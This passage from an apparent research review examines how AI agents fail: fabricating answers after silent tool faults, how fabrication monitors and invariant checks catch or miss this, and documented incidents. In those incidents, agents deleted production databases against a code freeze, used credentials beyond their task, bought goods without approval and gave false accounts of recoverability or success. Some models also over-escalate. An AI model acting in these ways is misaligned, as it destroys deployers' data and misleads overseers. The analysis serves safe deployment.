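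In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but did so for a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so they may have flagged some of the wrong values by chance. Telling agents to check every result made no measurable difference for the two models given that instruction.

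The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps agents handle tool errors. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning before acting, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But Kraishan found that models trained to reason at length detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than standard models from the same family. The reasoning models changed their approach more often after a fault, but recovered no more often.

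### Checking answers against tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor to catch fabrications. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the four agents, together with ordinary code. Once an error has appeared in a run, the model reviews each further step and can advise the agent, for example to stop repeating a call that cannot succeed. When the agent submits its answer, the monitor applies up to four checks:

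- If the task asks for a sum, count or average, code recalculates it from the retrieved rows and rejects an answer that does not match.
- Code picks out the main values in the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool output.
- If the answer contains no value to check, code asks the agent to restate its result.
- In the remaining cases, the model judges whether the answer addresses the question the user asked.

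The agent can revise a rejected answer and resubmit it once. An earlier version of the monitor simply prompted a model to judge whether the answer was fabricated. Of that version's 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones, which is consistent with the poor record of LLM judges in detecting false success.

With the full monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Fabrication fell for all four agents, but correct answers rose for only three and fell by 5.7 points for Claude Haiku. The experiment didn't test the stronger model's advice alone, so some of the overall gain may come from that advice and not from the checks. The advice also accounts for most of the cost. The monitor called its model an average of 6.4 times per run, while the agents took about 11 steps.

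With partial data, the monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It acts only after an error, and a truncated result does not produce one, so it never acted in 224 of 324 runs. Even if it acted in the revenue example, it would recalculate the total from the same half of the rows and get $32,000 again. The check on values is also lenient, because an answer passes if it contains one genuine figure.

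Detecting a truncated or unfiltered result requires information from outside that result. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes a harness that gets this information by sending extra queries. For example, if an agent queries a shop's catalogue for the number of blue shirts and gets 300, the harness then queries the number of shirts that are not blue and the number of all shirts. The blue and non-blue counts should add up to the total. If the catalogue is ignoring the colour filter, all three queries return 300, and the harness detects the error because the counts don't add up.

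Dip and colleagues tested this on seven open-weight models. Without protection, the agents gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with a silent fault. When the harness warned the agent that a count had failed the check, 70.1% of answers were still wrong, because agents usually reported the suspect number anyway. When the harness withheld the number, only 1.7% were wrong.

With the check, the agents gave no count in 95.8% of runs, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The check also misses faults that keep the numbers consistent with one another. On six kinds of fault that the researchers wrote after finishing the method, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

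### Whether stronger models avoid the problem

The four agents that Kaynar and colleagues tested were not the strongest available. The Llama 3.1 models date from 2024, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models. Studies of more capable models suggest that the problem remains, though those studies used different tasks and their rates are not directly comparable.

Dip and colleagues ran their counting tasks on three versions of GPT-5.6, which gave wrong counts in 59.0% to 89.4% of runs with faults. Warnings cut the rate for Sol, the worst of the three, from 89.4% to 11.3%, but had little effect on the other two.

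Zhang and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on e-commerce tasks from a company's real workflows. They placed one plausible but wrong value in the record of earlier steps and let the agent continue. Success rates fell from 72–83% with the correct value to 28–40% with the wrong one. Opus 4.8 noticed the error most often, in 34% of runs.

In that test, calling the original tool again could have supplied the correct value. Agents that noticed a problem and called the tool again completed the task 65.5% of the time, compared with 38.7% for agents that noticed but didn't call it again. Some agents that had the correct data later replaced it with a guess or added claims that it did not support.

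Agents can accept a bad value from a tool even when they know enough to answer correctly without it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) looked at questions that models could answer correctly on their own. When a tool returned a corrupted answer, models that were otherwise 85% to 94% accurate adopted it in 49% to 60% of cases.

### Eight weeks in one production system

The personal-assistant system that Wu studied shows how such errors play out over time. Its 22 incidents stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days, and Wu sorted them by mechanism:

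| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The production computer behaves differently from the development one | 1 | A character that a standard text tool could not process stopped the monitoring script for seven days |
| The design rests on a false assumption | 4 | A component searched for a file in the wrong folders |
| Software hides an error or strips out its cause | 5 | An exhausted usage quota reached the owner only as "502: Bad Gateway" |
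| The system turns bad input into false content | 4 | A model described an industry crisis that never happened |
| Someone skips a step, or a diagnostic tool cannot see the problem | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody added it to the schedule |

The invented crisis began with a malformed character in one of the roughly 290 notes that the assistant searched every night for common themes. The character, which came from a website, cut short a request to a language model, and the system received the error "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". A logging function wrote its messages to the same output channel that the next program read as data, so that program saved the errors as if they were findings.

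A second language model then looked for themes in a store full of error messages. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts many AI models), and the assistant sent this to its owner in a routine digest. All the automated tests still passed. The most important fix was one redirection in the code that sent log messages to a separate channel.

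One component ran for five days without its filter because the code looked for the missing file in three wrong places. The fault involved no fabrication by a model. The tests passed because they arranged their files according to the same wrong assumption. A related feature that should have recorded health scores also never ran during those five days. The fallback kept the assistant working, which made the fault harder to notice.

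During the 60-day silence, a backup to an external drive was failing. The operating system was blocking access to the drive, and it also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output. This was recorded as normal during the investigation. An empty result could mean either that there was nothing to find or that the tool could not look, as with the database searches by Li and colleagues.

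People reading the output had found most of these failures. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the system's automated checks would have fully caught none of them beforehand and given partial warning of two. For 12 of them, the checks did not cover that kind of problem. Wu judged that, with the checks added afterwards, the system would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring. By that estimate, automated checks are much better at stopping a known failure from returning than at catching a new one.

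### What experiments and incident records can show

Kaynar and colleagues changed what a tool returned and held everything else constant, so their results are good evidence that partial data causes fabrication. But they also chose the faults and how often each occurred. Their 17.3% rate depends on that mixture, so a deployer whose tools rarely return partial data should expect a different rate.

Public bug reports give a rough idea of which faults people encounter. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, 2026) classified 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public projects that supply tools to agents. Explicit errors made up 71% of the reported failures they used, and wrong or invalid content that arrived without an error made up 19%. They caution that these are shares of reports, not rates of failure in use. Silent faults probably make up more than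 19% of actual failures, since people can report only what they notice.

An experiment's final score can also hide whether an agent ignored evidence of the correct value or never received any. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can contain the same fault and end in the same wrong answer, even though a later tool call revealed the correct value in only one of them.

Wu's incident records show how long failures lasted and who found them. Experiments cannot easily measure either, because the researchers know where the fault is from the start. However, the records cover only one system, and its owner may read the output more attentively than most. Claude, the AI collaborator, helped write the incident reports and the paper, and no independent coders checked the classification. The records also omit failures that nobody had yet discovered, so the longest undetected failure may have lasted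 more than 60 days.

Deployers can use both methods on their own systems. Wu tests each new check by deliberately causing the problem it should detect. One such test did not set off the check's alarm, which led to the discovery of 67 existing checks that had passed every time for months without running any code.

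## Destructive actions and what incident records show about their causes

Researchers test agents on data that nobody minds losing, so evidence about agents that delete something their deployer still needs, or spend money they shouldn't, comes mostly from incident reports. Many of these reports rely on one party's account, such as that of the person who lost the data or the company that sold the tool. In a few cases several parties have given accounts, which makes it possible to trace events from the task the agent received to the recovery of the data.

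### Replit's production database, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-company community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. The app's live database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant nobody could change anything. SaaStr reports that the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters.

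After seeing some database queries return no results during the freeze, the agent ran commands that wiped the live data. A cautious reading is that it treated the empty results as a fault to repair, although an empty result can have harmless causes. SaaStr goes further and writes that the agent "panicked".

The agent could reach the live data because Replit then used a single database for previewing, testing and running an app, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* confirms. Lemkin had assumed that development work happened on a separate copy. The freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions, and SaaStr says that Replit's design left no way to enforce it.

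The agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin questioned it, according to Fortune (2025), though SaaStr accuses it of first trying to conceal what had happened. It then told Lemkin that it had "destroyed all database versions" and that he could not roll the database back. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs" (TechTarget), so its statement was a fabrication.

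A rollback limited the loss, but SaaStr says the agent's false answer about it nearly kept Lemkin from using it. Lemkin still lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online. Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases and confining the agent to the development database by default.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task when the agent encountered a mismatch between login credentials. The agent responded by deleting the storage volume that held the production database, which took nine seconds.

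When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had acted on its own to "fix" the mismatch and that "you never asked me to delete anything", as quoted by Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Crane also said that the agent had listed the safety rules it broke, including one against destructive actions without explicit permission. Such an explanation is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model writes it afterwards, when asked for one. But this explanation agrees with the account from Railway, the company that hosted the database.

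The agent needed a credential to delete the volume. Crane says it found an API token, which works like a password for software, in a file unrelated to its task. He had created the token to add and remove web domains. In a passage quoted by The Daily WTF, he says he did not know the token could also delete volumes, and that Railway gave no warning.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and says the token had access to the whole account, the broadest of four access levels. Narrower tokens existed, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

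Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, instead describes the credential as a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. This is almost certainly wrong. Crane and Railway had direct knowledge of the case, and both describe a Railway token even though they had reasons to blame each other.

Railway gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the command directly, the deletion was immediate and could not be undone. The command also made the backups appear to be gone. Crane announced that three months of reservations had disappeared, and PocketOS was down for 30 hours. Railway then recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in a 27 April post reproduced by Tom's Hardware (2026). Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by programs.

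PocketOS got its data back, but its safeguards were not enough to make this a safe failure. Crane believed the data were lost, and the recovery depended on Railway's staff.

### Amazon's Kiro agent, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and also uses itself. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of press reports, Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access during a bug-fixing task and took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Kiro caused the outage when it decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system, according to The Decoder. The details come from the Financial Times, which relied partly on unnamed Amazon employees.

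Amazon disputes the explanation in a public reply, attributing the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and arguing that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also calls the newspaper's report of a second outage entirely false. In the reply, Amazon does not describe what Kiro did or deny that Kiro made the change.

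Amazon says in the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Accounts differ on whether a second person should have approved the change. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro bypassed a required two-person sign-off, while The Decoder reports that no peer review was mandatory. Amazon says it introduced mandatory peer review for production access afterwards. These accounts would be consistent if sign-off was normal practice but no software enforced it.

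Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame permissions. Fortune (2026) reported that a later internal Amazon document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. The deletion could mean that the company was hiding a cause or correcting a mistake.

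### A live database taken for a disposable one, July 2026

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which Claude Opus 5 was working on a developer's personal website. The developer connected the agent directly to the site's live database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself.

The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of databases. Some Prisma commands work out what a structure should look like by wiping a scratch copy, called a shadow database, and replaying every past change in it. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the address of the shadow database. Prisma then wiped all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated list of changes. Two tables vanished completely because the list did not include them.

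Within minutes, the agent went from sending routine progress messages to writing that it had to stop and check for damage. It then reported that it had destroyed the database. Unlike Lemkin, the developer apparently did not have to ask for this disclosure. Most of the content was restored from backups and other sources, but the developer had to rebuild parts of the site.

The developer's Reddit post is the only evidence that the deletion took place. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) links three reports, but one is the post itself and the other two retell it. The mechanism is better supported. Madden (2026), who leads the team that makes Prisma, confirms in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the tool wipes a shadow database on every run without asking. If a live database's address were entered as the shadow database's, the tool would silently erase the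 live database, as Prisma's documentation warns.

Other recent cases have weaker evidence. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The report was based on a Reddit post that the poster had since removed. In another case, the loss of a reality show's finished season is well established, but an agent's part in it is not. Unnamed sources told a Swedish newspaper in October that an agent had deleted the season weeks before its premiere. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, also quotes the broadcaster's programme director, who denied that an agent had acted independently and blamed human error and a backup that didn't work.

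Agents have also spent money without permission. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen through a delivery service for $31.43, including fees. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask before making a purchase, and the company acknowledged that this safeguard had failed. As in the database cases, the agent had access that its task didn't require, here an account that could make purchases, and no working check stopped it from using that access.

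### What 290 reports of file misuse show

Finding out which causes are common requires many cases. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. They classed 158 as incidents (confirmed harm), 49 as exploits (someone demonstrated an attack) and 83 as weaknesses (flaws with no demonstrated effect). They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

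Agents overwrote files in 44% of the 207 incidents and exploits, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. One agent corrupted a settings file while installing a tool, then deleted the file along with the login tokens it held.

Among reports that said whether the user could recover, 40% described permanent loss (23% total and 17% partial). Another 29% took the user substantial effort to repair, for instance from backups, and 31% were easy to reverse. Lemkin and Crane were luckier than many users, and their well-known cases may make recovery seem more likely than it is.

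Zhong and colleagues also recorded how agents and users reacted, again leaving out reports that did not say:

| | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| **Agent's reaction** | |
| Carried on as if nothing had gone wrong | 68% |
| Recognised the harm and apologised | 21% |
| Made false statements about what had happened | 11% |
| **User's awareness** | |
| Noticed immediately | 83% |
| Noticed later | 10% |
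| Remained unaware | 8% |

A user can therefore notice a failure that the agent does not. In one report, the agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. If both sets of percentages described the same reports, then in at least 51% of them the user would have noticed at once while the agent carried on. The two sets cover somewhat different reports, so this figure is only a rough guide.

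An agent that does not notice it has caused harm can do more damage while the user is reacting, because it keeps working and may overwrite what the user could have saved. A rule telling the agent to stop after causing harm will not help in that case. The agents in the Replit, PocketOS and Prisma cases all admitted what they had done, which is unusual, and a written confession probably helps a case reach the news.

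The 83% figure should be treated with caution because people can report only the incidents they know about. Security researchers reported the cases that users never noticed, which mostly involved credential theft.

### Causes in the same reports

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports and allowed each report to have several. They found a model error in 168 reports, a harness failure in 218 and a problem with user approval in 105.

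| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | **168** | |
| Wrong action | 130 | Deleted files when asked to archive them |
| Instruction not followed | 56 | The rule had dropped out when the harness condensed a long session |
| Attacker's instruction followed | 21 | Leaked secrets after reading text planted on a web page |
| **Harness** | **218** | |
| Protection failed | 147 | Deleted a file with a typed command after the harness blocked its deletion tool |
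| Permissions did not suit the task | 130 | A user switched off delete protection to remove duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project |
| **User approval** | **105** | |
| Everything approved automatically | 80 | The user turned off approval requests to avoid answering hundreds of them |
| Request did not show the effect | 31 | A routine-looking command ran a script whose contents the user could not see |

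The causes of wrong actions ranged from misunderstanding the task to a punctuation error. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but did not mark the character as part of a name. In a command, "~" stands for the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that directory instead.

Harness failures outnumber model errors in the totals, but the mix of reports makes this an unreliable measure of which is more common. The 83 weaknesses and 49 exploits include many harness flaws that someone found without any agent making a mistake. In addition, 205 of the 290 reports are GitHub issues, which users file to tell maintainers about faults in a product, so the collection will contain many product faults.

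Some conclusions hold despite these problems. At least 86 of the 158 confirmed incidents involved the harness, even if all 132 exploits and weaknesses did too. The model and harness totals add up to 386, which is 96 more than the 290 reports, so at least 96 reports involved both. Zhong and colleagues conclude that files need protection that does not depend on the agent, and they built a file system in which an agent's changes can be undone.

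### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of incidents, including attacks as well as accidents, and agents of all kinds. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 types of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events made public between 2022 and early September 2026. They recorded a source and a supporting quotation for each, and whether a real party suffered harm.

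| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed by its finder or vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| All | 487 | 184 |

Harm occurred in 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker. Mistakes that hurt nobody rarely become public, so this 95% rate can't be applied to agent mistakes in general. The registry also includes driverless vehicles and other physical machines. Only 38 of the 92 failures involved a generative AI system that itself took the action, and 34 of those caused harm.

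The 92 records show that agents cause real damage without anyone attacking them, and some standard tests don't cover this. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a security benchmark with 1,054 cases, and found that an attacker's planted instruction triggers every case. So an agent could pass them all and still delete a database in response to a credential mismatch.

The number of known cases also depends on who collects them. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases of damage without an attacker, about twice the registry's figure. Cyera sells data security products, and Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, so both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Kumar and colleagues give no failure rates and warn readers not to calculate any from their counts.

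A published record can also be wrong or go out of date. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" among the consequences. The entry is dated 27 April, the same day Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, so a count of permanent losses based on it would wrongly include this incident. Kumar and colleagues likewise caution that a quotation in their registry shows that a source made a claim but doesn't confirm every detail of it.

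### Does more autonomy cause more harm?

The registry contains 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action. Harm occurred in 8% of those involving approval-gated systems, where a person must confirm important steps, and in 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems. Based on these figures, requiring approval might appear to cut the risk of harm by a factor of almost seven.

Kumar and colleagues reject this reading, and their detailed counts show why. The table divides the same records into events in real use (attacks, and failures with no attacker) and events that someone disclosed or demonstrated before any harm occurred. Each cell gives how many events involved harm, out of the total.

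| | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in real use | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |
| Disclosures and demonstrations | 1 of 76 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 117 | 2 of 26 |
| All records | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Within each row, approval-gated and fully autonomous systems have nearly the same rate of harm. At every level of autonomy, events in real use usually caused harm, and disclosures and demonstrations almost never did. The overall percentages differ mainly because security researchers supplied most of the approval-gated records. Only 2 of the 25 approval-gated records describe events in real use, compared with 33 of the 59 records on fully autonomous systems.

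Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every group had the same mix of sources. The adjusted shares were 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated systems, 34% for semi-autonomous ones and 45% for fully autonomous ones. The approval-gated figure depends on categories with only one or two records each, so these results don't show that autonomy makes no difference.

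A larger registry would not solve the problem without counts of ordinary use. Suppose approval-gated agents completed a million tasks for each harmful incident and fully autonomous agents completed a thousand. Approval would then be associated with a far lower risk. If the two numbers were reversed, it would be associated with a far higher one, yet the registry would look the same. The registry also rarely includes controls that worked, because nobody files a report when a person refuses to approve a destructive command and no harm occurs. A real benefit of approval would therefore be largely missing from the data.

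The registry's labels add another difficulty, because Kumar and colleagues assign them by what the agent did in the incident, not by how its maker describes the product. Kiro, which asks for authorisation by default, could therefore count as an approval-gated product but be recorded as more autonomous in the December outage. Wang and colleagues found all 12 of their failure types at both low and high autonomy.

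It is still reasonable to expect larger losses from agents that do more between checks, because they act quickly and an error can continue for longer before the next check. Testing this would require comparing the same agent on the same tasks with and without approval steps.

### Model error or wrong access

After an incident, the parties tend to disagree about whether the model made a mistake or had access it should never have had. Amazon blames access. Madden goes further, arguing that such deletions "aren't really agent failures" but failures of database tools. Madden describes an agent that was asked to change one field in a database's structure and dropped 87 tables. The tool's error message included the option that would override its warning, and the agent used it. Madden's company offers a new version of Prisma as the remedy, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

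The case for blaming the model is that it did something no reasonable reading of its task required. Nobody asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything, and Lemkin had repeatedly told Replit's agent to change nothing. The PocketOS agent's broad token allowed it to delete a volume, but the damage occurred only when the agent used the token to do so.

In all three incidents, changing either of the two causes would have prevented the loss. If Replit had kept separate databases, the same commands would have destroyed only test data. If Crane's token had worked only for web domains, Railway would have refused the deletion. If the developer had given Opus 5 a test database, Prisma would have erased that instead. Each loss would also have been prevented if the model had stopped to ask. Calling either one "the" cause is therefore partly a decision about who should fix the problem.

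Narrowing an agent's access blocks an action whatever its cause, even a mistake nobody foresaw. A better model makes mistakes less likely, but the worst one can still happen. Some model errors also start outside the model. In 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the text the model received no longer included the user's instruction, and improving the model alone would not restore it.

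Excessive access doesn't explain every destructive action, because some tasks require dangerous permissions. An agent that repairs a database's structure needs permission to change it, and a refund agent needs permission to issue payments. A refund agent that misreads a clearance code can pay the wrong customer while using only the access it needs, on an order it should be handling. To prevent such errors, the deployer has to rely on the model's judgement or on a check of each action.

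Amazon's argument that any tool or manual action could have caused the Kiro outage also ignores how likely each was to cause it. The engineer had the same permissions before Kiro used them. Whether AI contributed depends on whether a person in the same position would have deleted and recreated a live system to fix a bug, which Amazon's statement does not address. Abdelwahab's account better explains the problem. Railway built its interface for people and scripts that call a command for a known reason, but an agent may call the same command because it has misunderstood its task. Permissions that caused little trouble for years can become dangerous when an agent searches a disk for credentials and tries them.

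Incident records can't yet show how often excessive access contributes to harm. In the Agent Incident Registry, the field listing the tools an agent could use is marked "unknown" in all 487 records, and for 390 of them the sources contain no information on whether any safeguard held or failed.

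## Failing safely by stopping, handing over or undoing

Even when a refund agent needs the authority to issue payments, it can limit the harm from its mistakes. Suppose it can't tell whether an order contains clearance goods, which the retailer's policy excludes from refunds. It can decline the refund, hand the case to staff, or fall back to a simpler method, such as a fixed rule that looks up the clearance code without a language model. It can also act reversibly, for instance by scheduling the payment for the next morning so that staff can cancel it overnight.

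| Response | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | An agent that notices it should not act and tells the user | The agent refuses work it could do, or stops without telling anyone |
| Hand over | A person with the time, authority and information to take the case | Staff are overloaded or wrong, or get the case too late |
| Fall back | A simpler method whose error rate the deployer knows | The simpler method does worse work for weeks and nobody notices |
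| Act reversibly | A working way to undo the action, and someone who sees the mistake in time | Nobody sees the mistake, or its effects have already spread |

Declining, handing over and falling back all depend on the agent or its harness detecting a problem before the agent acts. Reversible actions also protect against mistakes nobody suspected at the time, such as a misread clearance code.

An agent can also ask the user a question and continue once it has the answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from handing over, because the agent keeps control of the task.

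### The handover rule

Deciding when an agent should hand over a case means weighing staff time against the errors that would otherwise get through. Engineers faced the same choice with pattern-recognition systems, which sort inputs such as printed characters into classes. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for deciding when such a system should reject an input instead of classifying it. In the version given in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), a mistake has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of *c*. The system should reject an input if the most likely class has a probability of at most 1 − *c*.

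The same reasoning works in dollars. Suppose an agent's intended action has a probability *p* of being wrong, a wrong action costs *L*, and a handover costs *h*. Acting then costs *p* × *L* on average, so handing over is cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than *h*, that is, when *p* is greater than *h*/*L*.

The retailer's staff spend six minutes on each case, which costs $6 at $60 an hour. If a wrong refund costs $120, counting the $80 payment and the work of correcting it, the agent should hand over any refund with more than a 5% chance of being wrong (6/120). For a large business order where a mistake would cost $5,000, that limit falls to 0.12%, or about one in 830.

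Suppose 9,000 of the month's 10,000 requests each have a 1% chance of error and the other 1,000 each have a 20% chance. At $120 per mistake, an agent that handles everything loses $34,800 on average, while staff who handle everything cost $60,000. If the agent hands only the 1,000 doubtful requests to staff, the total cost averages $16,800.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same threshold for agents built on language models. They prove that it is the only one that minimises expected cost if the agent's probabilities are accurate.

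### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that whoever takes the case is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops this assumption for an agent that can pass work to a more reliable one, which is right with probability *q*. A handover then costs *h* plus (1 − *q*) × *L* on average, so the limit at the last step before the action becomes *h*/*L* + (1 − *q*). If the retailer's staff get 1% of cases wrong, the limit rises from 5% to 6% for a $120 mistake. For a $5,000 mistake it rises from 0.12% to 1.12%, so almost all of that limit comes from the staff's error rate.

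Staff may struggle with the same cases as the agent. Suppose each mistake costs $120 and each handover costs $6. A customer sends a blurred photo of a damaged item, which the agent has a 20% chance of misjudging and staff an 18% chance. Acting costs $24 on average and handing over costs $27.60, so the agent should keep the case. If another request involves a policy exception that the agent gets wrong 10% of the time and staff 1%, acting costs $12 on average and handing over costs $7.20. The agent should hand over this case, even though its uncertainty is lower than for the photo. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* makes the general point that the best rule does not simply defer wherever the model is most uncertain.

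The other main assumption is that the agent knows its own chance of error. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed the probabilities were fully known, but engineers usually don't know them fully in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors.

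An overconfident agent acts too often. If it estimates a 3% chance of error when the true figure is 15%, it makes the refund at an average cost of $18 instead of handing over for $6. When more money is at stake, smaller errors in the estimate matter more. With $5,000 at stake, an agent that estimates 0.1% when the true figure is 1% saves $6 but loses $50 on average. An underconfident agent wastes money by handing over too often, spending $6 of staff time to avoid an average loss of $1.20.

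How well a handover works also depends on when it happens. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Staff who took over cases beyond the agent's abilities could, on average, make up for its limits, but they were much less effective once the customer had become upset. Staff who stepped in before the system called for them could resolve the issue and partly repair the customer's mood. In one comparison, chats that staff took over lasted 40.8% longer than similar chats that staff handled alone.

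### Where models set their own limits

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how readily eight models escalate. They gave each model decisions that people had actually faced, such as whether to approve a loan, and told it how accurate a simple prediction rule was for that kind of case. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

The stated accuracy at which a model would escalate half of its cases was estimated at 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. For two other models the estimate was above 100%, which means they would usually escalate even if the prediction were certain to be right. The prompts didn't say how to weigh a wrong decision against an escalation, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a deployer who replaces one model with another could greatly change how many cases reach staff, even if the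 instructions stay the same.

The researchers then told the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, which makes escalating the better choice when the chance of error is above 25%. This information alone barely helped Qwen3.5-9B, which chose correctly in 62% of cases without it and 64% with it. When the model could also reason at length, it chose correctly in 79% of cases. After training on worked examples of the calculation, it did so almost every time, as long as the prompt stated the accuracy. When the prompt left the accuracy out, the model made one up and chose correctly in about 84% of cases.

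Models can therefore learn the arithmetic easily, but they still need a reliable value for *p*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred models' estimates of their own accuracy and found overconfidence in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%, but only because large overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

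### Answering without knowing

Factual quizzes also show how readily models guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis has since updated. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

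In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort.

These percentages exclude the questions a model answered correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the quiz right, so it gave wrong answers to about 5% of all questions. Opus 5.5's published scores imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. It answered more questions correctly than Carbon but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

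The rates also change quickly and vary with effort level. OpenAI's fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort.

A quiz is only indirect evidence about how an agent will act. It tests what a model remembers, whereas a refund agent can look up the order. A model can decline a quiz question and move on, but an agent may have to abandon a task halfway through, despite instructions to complete it. Agents also make many errors without any doubt, such as when a tool returns half of the records and nothing shows that the rest are missing. A model can also get a low rate without much ability. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates at 8%, and a model that refused every question would score 0%.

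### Whether agents stop when they should

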